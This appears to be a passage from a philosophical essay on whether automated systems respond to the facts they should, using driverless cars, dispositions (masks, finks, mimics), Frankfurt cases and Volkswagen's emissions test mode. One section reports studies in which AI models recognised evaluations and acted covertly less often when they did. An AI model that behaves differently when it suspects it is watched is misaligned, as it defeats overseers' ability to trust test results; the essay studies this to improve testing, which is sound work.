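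Without Goalkeeper, the story is only a rumour that the ship's computers took the missile for a friendly one. Hansard (1983) records a defence minister telling Parliament that the computers had worked effectively and that the allegation was "without foundation". The government had an interest in denying a fault in its own warship, but the other accounts don't support the rumour either. In *RISKS-3.67 DIGEST* (1986), an issue of an online forum on computer failures, the moderator lists a press report that a call to London had jammed the ship's defences. A contributor, Rob MacLachlan, infers from a book on electronic warfare that the ship's radar receiver had a short list of signals that would trigger an alarm, and that the Exocet's was not on it. If so, the receiver had never classified the missile as friendly and only lacked an entry marking it as hostile.

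The Ministry of Defence's *Board of Inquiry* report on the loss of HMS Sheffield became public in 2017. According to Ash's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy*, it found that deficiencies had left the ship "not fully prepared". The missile example is best treated as a thought experiment, and it works as one because British ships also carried Exocets, so no one could tell from a missile's make which side had fired it.

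*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger of shortcuts in real systems. Developers now routinely brighten, darken and crop their training pictures, and they often start from networks trained on more than a million images, so a network that measured only brightness would be unlikely to succeed. The essay also cites work by Torralba and Efros (2011), in which a car classifier trained on one collection of images fell from 57% accuracy to 36% when tested on another. Despite this large drop, the classifier had evidently learned something about cars.

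The argument about brightness is convincing, but it extends only to features that developers have thought of. Brightening a picture does not change the outline of striding legs. The essay also argues that a common problem would have produced many failed systems to point to, but this argument is weaker because people have to notice a failure before they can report it. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that many researchers had unknowingly published newsgroup classifiers that would not generalise. All of these results concern text and image classifiers that are years old, so they cannot show how far the vision and language models of 2026 rely on shortcuts.

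### Pulling the fact and the feature apart

A tester can find out which of the two a system depends on by changing the fact while the feature stays the same, then changing the feature while the fact stays the same. For the car this takes four kinds of trial. The first has someone walking across the road, and the second a man whose bicycle hides his legs. The third has nobody in the road, only a walking figure painted on the tarmac to mark a footpath. The fourth is an empty road. (The people would have to be dummies, which are themselves only collections of cues, so the tester has to assume that the car treats a good dummy as it would treat a person.)

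Suppose the tester runs each kind of trial 100 times and counts how often the car brakes. All the figures are invented.

| First car | Striding outline | No striding outline |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the road | 99 | 20 |
| Nobody in the road | 70 | 1 |

Write B(f, c) for the number in a cell, where f is 1 if there is a person and c is 1 if there is an outline. The effect of the *fact*, with the feature held fixed, is

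- B(1,1) − B(0,1) = 99 − 70 = 29 with the outline
- B(1,0) − B(0,0) = 20 − 1 = 19 without it

The effect of the *feature*, with the fact held fixed, is

- B(1,1) − B(1,0) = 99 − 20 = 79 with a person
- B(0,1) − B(0,0) = 70 − 1 = 69 without one

The outline matters to this car about three times as much as the person does. A second car has a different classifier:

| Second car | Striding outline | No striding outline |
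|---|---|---|
| Person in the road | 95 | 90 |
| Nobody in the road | 6 | 1 |

Here a person makes a difference of 89 in both columns, and the outline a difference of 5 in both rows.

A road test in ordinary traffic could easily favour the first car. If 960 of every 1,000 people in the road show a striding outline, the first car stops for about 958 of the 1,000 and the second for 948. In the newsgroup result, too, the worse classifier scored higher as long as the test data resembled the training data. If the share of people without the outline is *s*, the first car stops for (99 − 79*s*)% of people and the second for (95 − 5*s*)%, so the second does better once *s* exceeds 4/74, or about 5.4%. The share might well be higher than that on a street with a busy cycle shop or a hospital.

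The four numbers should stay separate because an average can hide important differences between cars. Suppose one car brakes only when both a person and an outline are present, and another brakes when either is present. Averaged over the table, the person and the outline have equal effects in both cars. But the first car never stops for the man with the bicycle, while the second stops for him every time but also brakes for paint. It is also not enough for the outline to make no difference, since a car that brakes in all 400 trials does so regardless of both the outline and the person.

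The tester also has to suspect the right feature. Explanations like those in the husky study can suggest candidates, but a trial rarely changes only one thing. A bicycle hides a man's legs but also adds two wheels and a metal frame. If the car also misses a woman in a wheelchair and a man in an ankle-length coat, the hidden legs are the likely cause. If it misses only the man with the bicycle, the tester should look for another explanation.

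### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Kant's shopkeeper is a version of this problem in moral philosophy. He charges every customer a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Profit accompanies fairness in his shop, as snow accompanies the wolves. To find out whether fairness or profit motivates him, we would have to know what he would do with a customer he could cheat without anyone finding out.

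But failing such a test doesn't always show that someone acted for the wrong reason. Julia Markovits imagines a fanatical dog lover who risks his life to save strangers from drowning, but would have left them in the water if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. He still seems to have saved them for their own sake. So a bad result in one scenario counts against how someone responds to reasons in general, but doesn't settle why they acted as they did in the actual case.

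The same distinction applies to a single stop. Suppose a woman walks out and the first car brakes. Without her, there would have been no outline and the car would have driven on, so in one sense it stopped because of her. But it did not stop because she was a *person*, since a painted figure would usually have had the same effect. The difference matters for predicting who else the car will stop for.

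None of this requires the car to have moral thoughts. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that doing so is wrong. On her view, Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which makes it right to help him, even though Huck doesn't see it as a moral reason. Likewise, the fault in the first car is that its classifier responds to legs, not that it lacks the concept of a moral reason.

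### Don't people use cues too?

The manufacturer of the first car could answer that human drivers do the same. They recognize a person in the road by visible features such as shape, movement and perhaps a coat, so a good enough dummy would fool them. If a tester kept every visible feature the same and changed only whether the figure was a person, no driver would respond differently, so all of them would fail the test.

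That is true, so the test cannot require a response that bypasses all cues, but it can measure how much of the dependence on the fact remains when a particular cue is missing. When the person and the outline are both present, the first car brakes 98 more times in 100 than on an empty road. When there is a person but no outline, the difference is 19, so about 19% of the dependence remains. For the second car the differences are 94 and 89, so about 95% remains.

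People usually do well on this measure because they have several cues and can replace one with another. A driver who can't see a cyclist's legs can see his head or the way the bicycle moves, and if still unsure can slow down and look again. But the driver may do badly at night, when he sees the cyclist only because of a pale coat and would miss him in a dark one. His responsiveness to people in the road is poor in that situation, so the measure gives the right result. The difference between drivers and classifiers is how much of this responsiveness remains when a cue is missing, and classifiers could sometimes keep more of it.

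This reply has a limit, since any perceiver would fail in some cases where the cue and the fact occur separately. Someone still has to decide which of these cases to include in the test. People with hidden legs belong in it because the car will meet them. Perfect replicas of people probably don't, at least for a city car. They might belong in a test of a weapon, since an enemy who learns which cue the weapon uses has a strong reason to imitate that cue.

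### When a proxy is good enough

Detecting a proxy can be enough for a system if something ensures that the proxy is present whenever the fact is. Suppose workers in a closed depot wear jackets with radio tags, and vehicles stop when they detect a tag. A gate that opens only to people wearing a working tag ensures that everyone who enters through it has one, and a broken tag is found there, before its wearer is near a vehicle. The vehicles won't stop for a trespasser who climbs the fence without a tag, so the operator has to decide whether to include trespassers in the range of cases used to test the system.

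In one simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless features to a set of product reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both in the test data, where it no longer indicated the class. The researchers then picked pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. A user could not have told from the validation scores which classifier in a pair relied on the meaningless features.

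A system that relies on a proxy can also do well overall while putting some people at much greater risk. In ordinary traffic, the first car fails to stop for 42 people in 1,000 and the second for 52, so the first is safer overall. But the first car fails to stop for 80% of people whose legs are hidden, compared with 1% of everyone else. For the second car, the figures are 10% and 5%. A regulator could reasonably prefer the second car even though it fails to stop for more people. If the second car's total were far worse, the regulator might have to accept the first, but the first car would still not be responsive to people in the road.

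A human in the system can enable it to respond to the fact itself, provided that he has his own access to that fact. Suppose the driver of the first car watches the road and brakes in 60% of the cases the car misses. The system then brakes for 68 in 100 people without an outline, up from 20. If he looks up only when the alert sounds, and the outline triggers the alert, the figure stays at 20. A commander who sees only the word "hostile" on a screen is in the same position as the driver who waits for the alert. She has a moral reason not to fire on her own side, but she receives only the proxy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about air crashes that result from erroneous sensor data, where human reasoning is bound to lead to flawed outcomes.

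People may have a better chance of restoring the link before anyone uses the system. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of the newsgroup classifier to online workers with no training in machine learning and asked them which words it should ignore. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The rounds took just under 11 minutes of work for each path. Anybody can tell that an author's name has nothing to do with atheism, but the outline of a walking person looks like what a car's classifier ought to be using, and a reviewer who saw it highlighted might well approve.

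## Safeguards, mode switches and test conditions that hide a disposition

Even after checking whether a car responds to people or only to the outline of someone walking, a tester can misjudge it, because something else may interfere with its response. Suppose the car's planner brakes for everyone, but a fault in the test track's remote control keeps the brakes off. "If someone stepped out, the car would stop" is then false, although the car has everything it needs to stop. Or suppose the planner ignores people, but a technician stops the car by remote control whenever a dummy appears. The sentence is then true, although the car can't stop for people on its own. Philosophers have mostly studied such interference in simpler things, such as glasses and electric wires.

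### Masks, finks and mimics

Fragility is a disposition to break when struck. The obvious way to define a disposition is to say that an object has it at a given time if and only if the object would give the response if it met the stimulus at that time. Lewis (1997) calls this the simple conditional analysis in *Finkish Dispositions*. Interference can make this definition exclude objects that have the disposition and include objects that lack it.

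A mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, describes a glass cup with packing inside. When such a cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup would survive a knock, but it is still fragile. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, calls this kind of interference an antidote. Arsenic is still poisonous inside someone who has taken dimercaprol, which counteracts it.

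A fink creates or removes the disposition itself just when the stimulus arrives. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek quotes a case C. B. Martin published in 1994, in which a machine makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is dead until then. On a reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire go dead when touched. Lewis points out that the reverse-cycle machine could simply be a fast circuit-breaker, which cuts the current before it can electrocute anyone.

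With a mimic, the object lacks the disposition and something else produces the behaviour. In Johnston's example, a gold chalice isn't fragile, but an angel who finds it garish has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. In Lewis's more ordinary example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who picks on him will regret it because his very big brother, who is neither, is disposed to protect him.

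Masks and finks can be hard to tell apart. Bird imagines an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug at the first provocation, he stops being irascible for a while, so the drug is a fink. If he bites his tongue instead, he is still irascible but hides it, so his restraint is a mask. Similarly, if something stops a vehicle from braking while its planner still ranks braking first, the interference is a mask.

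The simple analysis can also fail without any interference. Hájek considers a glass with a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck. He thinks the glass is fragile, even though it is false that it *would* break, since it might not. Some philosophers disagree because they think there is always a fact about how such a chance event would have turned out. One missed stop therefore doesn't prove that a car lacks the disposition to stop.

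### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps a conditional but adds the property that does the causal work, which he calls the causal basis. For a glass, this would be something about its molecular structure. On his repaired analysis, an object *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has some intrinsic property *B* at *t*, and there is some later time *t′*, such that:

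- if *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept *B* until *t′*,
- then *s* and *x*'s having *B* would together cause *x* to give *r*, and *B* would be all that *x*'s own intrinsic properties needed to contribute.

An intrinsic property of an object is one that an exact copy would share, wherever the copy was. Requiring an intrinsic property excludes Willie, since a copy of him without the brother would be harmless. The requirement that *x* keep *B* handles the circuit-breaker case, because we ask what would happen if the wire stayed live. The last clause excludes objects that have only part of a basis and would gain the rest on being struck. A car with good brakes that loads its pedestrian detector only when an inspector arrives has only part of the basis, so on an ordinary day it isn't disposed to stop for pedestrians.

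Lewis rejects holding all of the glass's intrinsic properties fixed, because a glass that kept all of them couldn't bend, vibrate or crack, so it would never break. The rule that the mechanism stays fixed carries the same risk. If an investigator froze every state of the planner along with its design, the planner could never respond to anyone.

The repair handles finks better than masks. Arsenic keeps the causal basis of its power to kill inside someone who has taken the antidote dimercaprol, but the person survives. Lewis would change the stimulus to "swallowed without its antidote", and suspects that the disagreement is only about book-keeping. Bird replies that different poisons have different antidotes. Suppose we define a poison as something that kills anyone who has taken no antidote to *any* poison. That definition can't explain why cobra venom kills someone who took dimercaprol before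 he was bitten, because he had taken an antidote, though to a different poison. Bird adds that nobody could list all the antidotes.

Busck Gundersen (2017) examines strategies for defending Lewis's analysis against masks and mimics, and concludes that none succeeds. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* proposes a reformulation that is meant to avoid masks. An engineer who writes that a planner will brake "unless something interferes" has Bird's problem, because no one can test the claim until she says which interferences she means. She can at least list the ones she knows about, such as a rule, a filter or a driver with his foot on the accelerator.

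### Frankfurt's cases

Theorists of responsibility faced a version of this problem decades before Martin's article. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, rejected the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, give a Frankfurt-style example. Laertes is about to stab Hamlet. Claudius has put a device in Laertes' brain that can force him to go through with it, and Claudius will switch it on if Laertes seems about to change his mind. Laertes stabs Hamlet of his own accord, so the device stays off.

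Laertes seems fully responsible, although he would have stabbed Hamlet even if he had seen a sufficient reason to spare him. Fischer and Ravizza don't count the idle device as part of the mechanism, so they can hold Laertes responsible without claiming that he could have done otherwise.

Michael Smith draws a different conclusion. He thinks responsibility requires the capacities to form correct beliefs about what one ought to do and to act on them. In his view, these capacities are like dispositions, and Claudius is only a fink or a mask. Laertes is still able to spare Hamlet, just as the cup in its packing is still fragile, so Frankfurt's example no longer refutes the principle. Smith and Fischer both set the device aside when they assess Laertes, but they disagree about whether what is left is an ability to do otherwise.

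Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara defend similar views, which philosophers call the new dispositionalism. According to *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, their central claim is that abilities are dispositions to do what one intends to do. On this view, an unexercised ability is no more mysterious than the fragility of a glass that nobody drops, and determinism is compatible with both.

Randolph Clarke accepts that one kind of capacity to act is a disposition, but argues that this leaves the main questions about free will unresolved. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, independently reached largely the same conclusions. She distinguishes global abilities, which a person has across a range of circumstances, from local abilities, which concern the person's actual circumstances. A pianist on a desert island with no piano has the global ability to play but lacks the local one. Laertes has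 a global ability to refrain from stabbing people, but one can still doubt that he could have refrained with Claudius watching. A car buyer wants to know the car's global abilities, while the family of someone it hit will want to know whether it could have stopped on that street.

Cohen and Handfield accept Smith's treatment of Laertes but argue that it fails when the interference comes from inside the agent. Their example is Frankfurt's willing addict, who takes a drug because she wants to. She may never notice that a craving would force her to take it if she stopped. She seems as responsible as Laertes. But her addiction is part of her, and Cohen and Handfield conjecture that nothing can mask or fink a disposition from inside the thing that has it. A glass that turned tough by itself whenever something struck it would not be fragile. If so, the addict has no masked ability to abstain, and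 Smith must either excuse her or give up the principle he defends.

Smith might reply that the addiction isn't part of the addict's real self. Cohen and Handfield answer that this reply would need an independent reason, and that it would give the same ability to an *unwilling* addict, who struggles against the drug and seems blameless. Lewis disagrees with their conjecture, because he thinks a glass can have one property that would make it break when struck and another that would make it lose the first property when struck, and so have two opposite dispositions at once.

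### Whether the interfering part belongs to the system

This dispute matters for human-machine systems because some of their parts are designed to interfere with others. Suppose a planner sometimes steers for too narrow a gap between two pedestrians. A separate safety filter checks each path and brakes if it passes within a metre of anyone. The planner has a dangerous disposition, but the filter masks it and, to someone watching from the pavement, mimics a good planner.

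Nothing is masked at the level of the whole car. The car responds to pedestrians by braking through the filter, just as Willie and his brother are dangerous as a pair. Lewis allows systems of two parts to have their own dispositions.

A filter can also block a good response. Suppose the planner would swerve around a child who has fallen off a scooter, but the filter blocks sharp steering above 40 km/h. The filter masks the planner's capacity to avoid the child. On Cohen and Handfield's view, the *car* has no capacity to avoid the child, not even a masked one. The rule that cancels braking for people with bicycles works in the same way. Knowing that the planner has the capacity is still useful, because the engineer can then repair the car by changing the filter.

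Cohen and Handfield borrow a test from the philosopher Sungho Choi that helps to locate the boundary. The test is to imagine an exact copy of the object under the same laws of nature and ask whether the copy clearly has the disposition. Every copy of the car includes the filter if it runs on a computer in the car, but if the filter runs on the operator's server, a copy of the car alone will drive into the gap. Using the test therefore requires first deciding what to copy.

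Mecacci and Santoni de Sio define the driving system to include the driver, the vehicle, the traffic environment, and the social, legal and political infrastructure. With a boundary this wide, hardly any safeguard could count as outside interference, and an operator could claim credit for a police officer who happened to be directing traffic during the test. A better rule is to count a safeguard as part of the system only if it will be working in every scenario the claim covers. Under this rule, a filter that customers can switch off to shorten their journeys doesn't count as part of the system when the claim covers all journeys.

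Hájek suggests another way to handle this: name the environment along with the stimulus. A match in his kitchen is disposed to light when struck, but an identical match in a vacuum isn't. Similarly, an engineer could certify that a car stops for pedestrians *while connected to the server*, and the reader would know to ask what happens when the connection drops.

A car that hands over control when the scene becomes hard behaves more like a fink. Suppose there are workers among the cones at roadworks ahead. They are a reason to slow down, but the confusing scene also makes the automation switch itself off. If the driver is ready, his capacity to respond replaces the automation's. Lewis describes a similar case, a glass that loses one basis for its fragility when struck and at once gains another, so it still breaks, but not because of the fragility it had before. The car may still slow down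 for the workers, but the automation's good results on easy roads are no evidence that it will.

The swap can also leave a period when neither the automation nor the driver can respond. If the automation disengages at once and the driver needs four seconds to understand the scene, a car travelling at 90 km/h covers 100 metres in that time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that a driver may badly overestimate his ability to take back control, while a manufacturer that knows this has him accept responsibility in its terms and conditions.

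Records that treat the automation separately can hide failures of the whole system. Suppose a fleet meets people in the road 1,000 times. In 900 easy scenes, the automation stops every time. In the 100 hard ones, it hands over to the drivers, who stop in 70. The automation's record is 900 stops out of 900, even though the whole system failed to stop 30 times.

In the third case, a remote operator watches the road attentively while an inspector sits beside him but reads the news once she leaves. This differs slightly from Martin's wire because the test, rather than the pedestrian, makes him attentive, but the result is equally misleading. "If someone stepped out, the operator would stop the car" is true throughout the inspection and false for the rest of the week. But if the company always has a second person in the room, that person is part of the system, and the operator's attention is as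 real as anyone's.

| Interference | Verdict on the component | Verdict on the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks a dangerous path | The planner is unsafe, and the filter masks this | Responsive wherever the filter is working |
| Filter blocks a swerve around a child | The planner can avoid him, and the filter masks this | Unresponsive unless another part avoids him |
| Automation hands over in a hard scene | The automation's capacity disappears | Responsive only if the driver is ready in time |
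| Inspector makes the operator attentive | The operator is inattentive without her | Responsive only if someone is always there |

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen built a switch of this kind into diesel cars. The United States Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation (2015) described software that used inputs including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to sense whether a car was undergoing an official emissions test. During the test, the software ran the engine with settings that met the limits for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. At other times it used what the company called the "road calibration", which made the emission controls less effective and raised emissions of these gases to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

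The emission controls could therefore do what the test required, and the cars did meet the limit in the laboratory. The mistake was to infer that they would also meet it on the road. In the terms used for Martin's wire, the test made the car clean for as long as the test lasted. Because the switch was inside the car, the cars had a disposition to run cleanly under test conditions, rather than a disposition to run cleanly on the road that something was masking.

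Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, had found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. One exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third generally stayed at or below it, which showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary driving. These measurements weren't enough to explain why the other two exceeded it. The explanation came from further tests by regulators and, in September 2015, the company's admission.

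A device that changes an engine's behaviour with the conditions can be legitimate. American rules define a "defeat device" as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet, but they allow exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. There may also be a good reason for a car to behave differently on ice, but the steering wheel's position during a laboratory test is not a good reason for an engine to emit less.

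### AI models that recognise evaluations

Something similar can happen with AI models, even if nobody writes a switch for it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) looked for covert actions, such as a model secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They also examined the models' written reasoning for signs that a model had recognised it was being evaluated. In one training run, the rate of such signs rose from 2% to 20.6%.

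This figure measures what appears in the written reasoning. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility without behaving any differently. But Schoen and colleagues also found causal evidence that awareness of being evaluated reduces covert behaviour and that unawareness increases it, so the figure is relevant to every other result from the same tests.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of the runs in which it recognises a test and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 2% of the tests, its overall rate of covert action is about 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the rate falls to about 8.1%, and at 80% it falls to 2.8%. The model seems to be improving, but it still acts covertly in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't recognise a test.

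Other measurements used different methods, so one can't compare the percentages directly. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92. This shows that the model could recognise many evaluations when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted.

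*System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with that suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested so often in preliminary tests that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of it. Apollo had seen no flagrant misbehaviour, but thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

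This evidence doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive their testers, since a model can learn to associate artificial-looking situations with careful behaviour, much as a classifier can learn to associate snow with wolves. The motive makes little difference to a tester, because if behaviour depends on whether a situation looks like a test, the results apply only to situations that look like one. The evidence is also limited to particular models, all of which now have successors.

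### What testers can do

The simplest precaution is not to announce the test. An operator who never knows which alarms are staged can't save his attention for them. Once he knows that such tests happen, he may become more attentive all the time. The programme of tests is then one of the safeguards, and the good results will last only as long as it does. With software, the tester has to remove whatever distinguishes the test from ordinary use. She can move the steering wheel during an emissions test, or build an AI evaluation from real requests, but she can remove only the cues she has thought of.

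Researchers can suppress a model's internal signs that it recognises a test, as Anthropic did, without listing every cue. But the intervention may also disturb something else. If the model then behaves worse, that might be because it no longer recognises the test, or because the researchers have damaged a representation it needs to behave well.

Field data avoid artificial test conditions, and road measurements exposed the discrepancy in the Volkswagen case. But safeguards are usually on in the field, so the record shows little about what a faulty planner would do without its filter. The record may also come from the sensors whose failures the tester wants to find. If the classifier mistakes a man with a bicycle for a shadow and the car narrowly misses him, the log will show a shadow but won't record a near miss.

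A tester can find out what a safeguard hides by running the same scenarios with it on and off. Suppose two cars each hit 2 dummies in 1,000 runs with their filters on. With the filters off, the first hits 4 and the second hits 100. The cars are equally safe while everything works, but if both filters fail, the second hits dummies 25 times as often as the first.

Switching off a safeguard can change how the driver and other parts of the system behave. A driver who knows that the filter is off will probably watch the road more closely, and a planner that gets its speed estimates from the filter may fail without them. Switching off the safeguard is also too dangerous on a public road. The tester can use a simulator instead, but then she has to check that the software behaves the same way there as on the road.

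## Whether responsiveness comes in degrees or meets a threshold

A tester who has allowed for proxies and safeguards has a list of scenarios in which the car stopped and scenarios in which it didn't. She can use the list to classify the car as responsive or unresponsive, or to rate how responsive it is.

For Fischer and Ravizza, a mechanism either is moderately reasons-responsive or isn't. Coates and Swenson report that Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold concept but allow that blameworthiness comes in degrees. On this view, someone who barely meets the conditions for responsibility is as responsible as anyone else who meets them, though she may deserve less blame. Fischer and Ravizza's book is worded more loosely, calling a mechanism moderately responsive "to the extent that" the agent would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern and react to at least one of them.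 This wording allows for degrees because a pattern can be more or less understandable, even though the agent either would react to at least one reason or wouldn't.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a "reasonable threshold" of reliability that depends on the purpose. A car that carries trained staff around a depot at walking pace could pass with a level of reliability that would be too low for a city street. This threshold concerns only how reliably the system responds to features of the world. They also ask that a system "sufficiently" track human reasons, which seems to require a second threshold.

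### Marcia and Thomas, Alexandra and Davis

Thomas makes the same promise as Marcia, the depressed friend who never turns up at the airport, but he breaks it because one of his favourite films is on television and he doesn't feel like going out. Both know they ought to go, and both would leave home for a million dollars or to escape a fire. They therefore both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, but Thomas seems to deserve more blame.

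Coates and Swenson explain this by how much the actual situation would have to change before each of them reacted. The closer the nearest scenario in which the same mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason, the more reactive the agent is, and the more responsible. Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if the television had been duller. Marcia would have needed something like the fire or the money. On their analysis, it was harder for her to go in the sense that the nearest scenario in which she goes is further away. The causal pressure on the two of them may be the same.

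Coates and Swenson take the idea of distance between possible worlds from Lewis's work on counterfactuals. Two worlds that differ by one blade of grass are close, but counting differences isn't enough. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man climbs El Capitan without falling. A world in which he slips and a brief failure of gravity lifts him to the top may share many facts with ours, but a world in which he falls to his death is closer because it keeps the laws of nature. Coates and Swenson conclude that we have to judge similarity as a whole and in context. Their one firm principle, added to deal with Frankfurt's cases, is that only differences in the causal chain leading to the action count. A murderer with an idle device in his brain is therefore no less responsible than one without it.

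The contrast between Marcia and Thomas depends partly on what stays fixed. Marcia's depression is part of her mechanism, so it is present in every scenario, whereas Thomas's laziness can vary. If his laziness is part of his mechanism too, we can no longer use the scenarios in which he feels less lazy. We can still use the scenario in which the television programme is duller, so the verdict still holds, but with less evidence for it.

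Coates and Swenson's measure of receptivity doesn't use distances. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop. Either would have held back on noticing the security cameras, and might easily have noticed them, so they are about equally reactive. Coates and Swenson think Alexandra is less responsible because she is less receptive. An agent can be less receptive in two ways. She may register a narrower range of reasons, as most of us do compared with a wine expert when choosing a bottle. Or the pattern of reasons she registers may make less sense. Larry, who has little money to spare, thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but doesn't think a price somewhat over $500 is excessive. He isn't plainly irrational, but his pattern makes less sense than that of someone equally poor who would refuse both prices.

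One objection is that bigots would receive too little blame, since they seem not to recognize the reasons for treating people equally. Coates and Swenson answer that a racist who has dulled his own receptivity through years of choosing hateful thoughts is responsible for having done so, and his responsibility isn't much reduced. They accept that other racists are less responsible. They think a racist in the American South before the Civil War was blameworthy, but less so than a racist today.

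Other philosophers have moved towards a scale. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, starts from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive, in acting, to reasons for or against it. Kaiserman (2023), in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore's concession that his own theory yields only a scale, with no line between responsible and non-responsible conduct. Coates and Swenson avoid that result because they keep a minimum and grade only the people above it.

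### A scale for a system

The two measures of receptivity carry over to a human-machine system fairly easily. To measure range, a tester lists the kinds of reason the system should register, such as people in the road, sirens behind and a new speed policy near a school, and counts how many it registers. To measure intelligibility, she takes pairs of scenarios that should come out alike and counts how many break the likeness condition, then does the same for order. A car that always registers people but never sirens has a narrow range but may still show a sensible pattern within it.

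Reactivity is harder to grade. Two copies of one car could have a rule that lets the planner brake hard only below 50 km/h. One might meet a pedestrian at 51 km/h and the other at 90 km/h. In both, the planner would rank braking first, but the rule would cancel the command and the car would hit the pedestrian. The slower copy would have braked hard if it had been going 2 km/h slower, while the faster one would have had to be going more than 40 km/h slower. On Coates and Swenson's measure, the slower copy is far more reactive, although both have the same hardware, software and rules. That may suit their purpose of grading responsibility for a single action, but the measure is useless for rating the design because it mostly reflects how fast each copy happened to be going.

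Even for a single collision, someone has to define the distance. Speed, light and position each have a unit, but there is no obvious way to compare 2 km/h with half a metre. The camera image offers a common unit, since one could count the pixels that would have to change. But Ratti (2026) notes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that altering a few pixels, too slightly for a person to see, can make a machine-learning system fail. If equally slight alterations can turn a failure into a success, then by this measure nearly every failure was close to a success.

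A more useful measure is how often the necessary change occurs in ordinary traffic. A scenario is close if cars on that street are 2 km/h slower on every third trip, and remote if they are 40 km/h slower once a year. This requires data, but an operator usually has some. Frequency also does not capture the strength of a reason, which matters in Marcia's case because the fire and the money are both unusual and much stronger reasons than a promise. A tester should report separately how much stronger the reason would have to be before the system acted on it.

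A measure based only on the nearest scenario in which the system reacts works poorly when the system's behavior is partly random. A car that brakes in 1 of 100 runs of exactly the same scene and a car that brakes in 99 both react in a scenario at almost no distance, so the measure can't separate them. They differ in the share of scenarios within a given distance in which the system acts as it should. If that distance is large enough to include the whole test, the share is the overall success rate that manufacturers often quote.

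### The Fallibility Paradox

A near-perfect success rate raises a separate problem. In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Sripada (2019) imagines Fei, who performs 1,000 trials of a Stroop task. In this standard psychological test, the name of one colour appears in ink of another, and the participant must respond to either the word or the ink colour and ignore the other. Fei cares deeply about doing well, tries equally hard every time and gets 996 trials right.

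She responds in the same extremely reliable way on all 1,000 trials, so she is reasons-responsive even on the four she gets wrong. If she meets the other conditions for responsibility, such as knowing what she is doing, the theory seems to make her responsible for those four errors, even though she cannot prevent rare errors.

The psychology behind the example is sound. Sripada cites findings that people typically err on 5 to 10 per cent of the trials in which the word names a different colour from the ink. Rewards for accuracy lower the error rate, but almost nobody completes a long experiment without a mistake, and very large rewards can make people do worse. On a common model, a decision drifts towards one response or the other until it reaches a boundary. Attention pushes it towards the correct boundary, but random noise occasionally carries it across the wrong one.

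One reply is that Fei can't avoid making *some* errors but could have avoided each one she made. If she has a 99.6 per cent chance of success on each of 1,000 independent trials, her chance of getting them all right is only about 1.8 per cent. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, whom Sripada cites, described a similar case in lotteries, where one can reasonably expect each ticket to lose while knowing that one of them will win. The reply is logically correct, but it is a weaker ground for holding Fei responsible, since she did nothing on the four trials that she hadn't done on the other 996.

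A defender could instead claim that a different mechanism was at work on those four trials. Sripada finds this implausible because the trials are so alike. A defender could also distinguish the trials by saying that only the correct responses came from Fei's goals and values, but Sripada argues that this abandons the theory for a rival, valuationism, which holds people responsible for what expresses their values. Requiring more reactivity, as David Brink and Dana Nelkin do, does not help either, because Fei would pass any threshold short of perfection, and requiring perfection would excuse everybody. Sripada also argues that assessing the whole agent instead of the mechanism makes little difference.

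Fischer and Ravizza separate responsibility from blame, so they could also answer that Fei is responsible for her errors but deserves no blame for them. I think most people would find that easier to accept, but the theory would then do little to explain why she deserves no blame.

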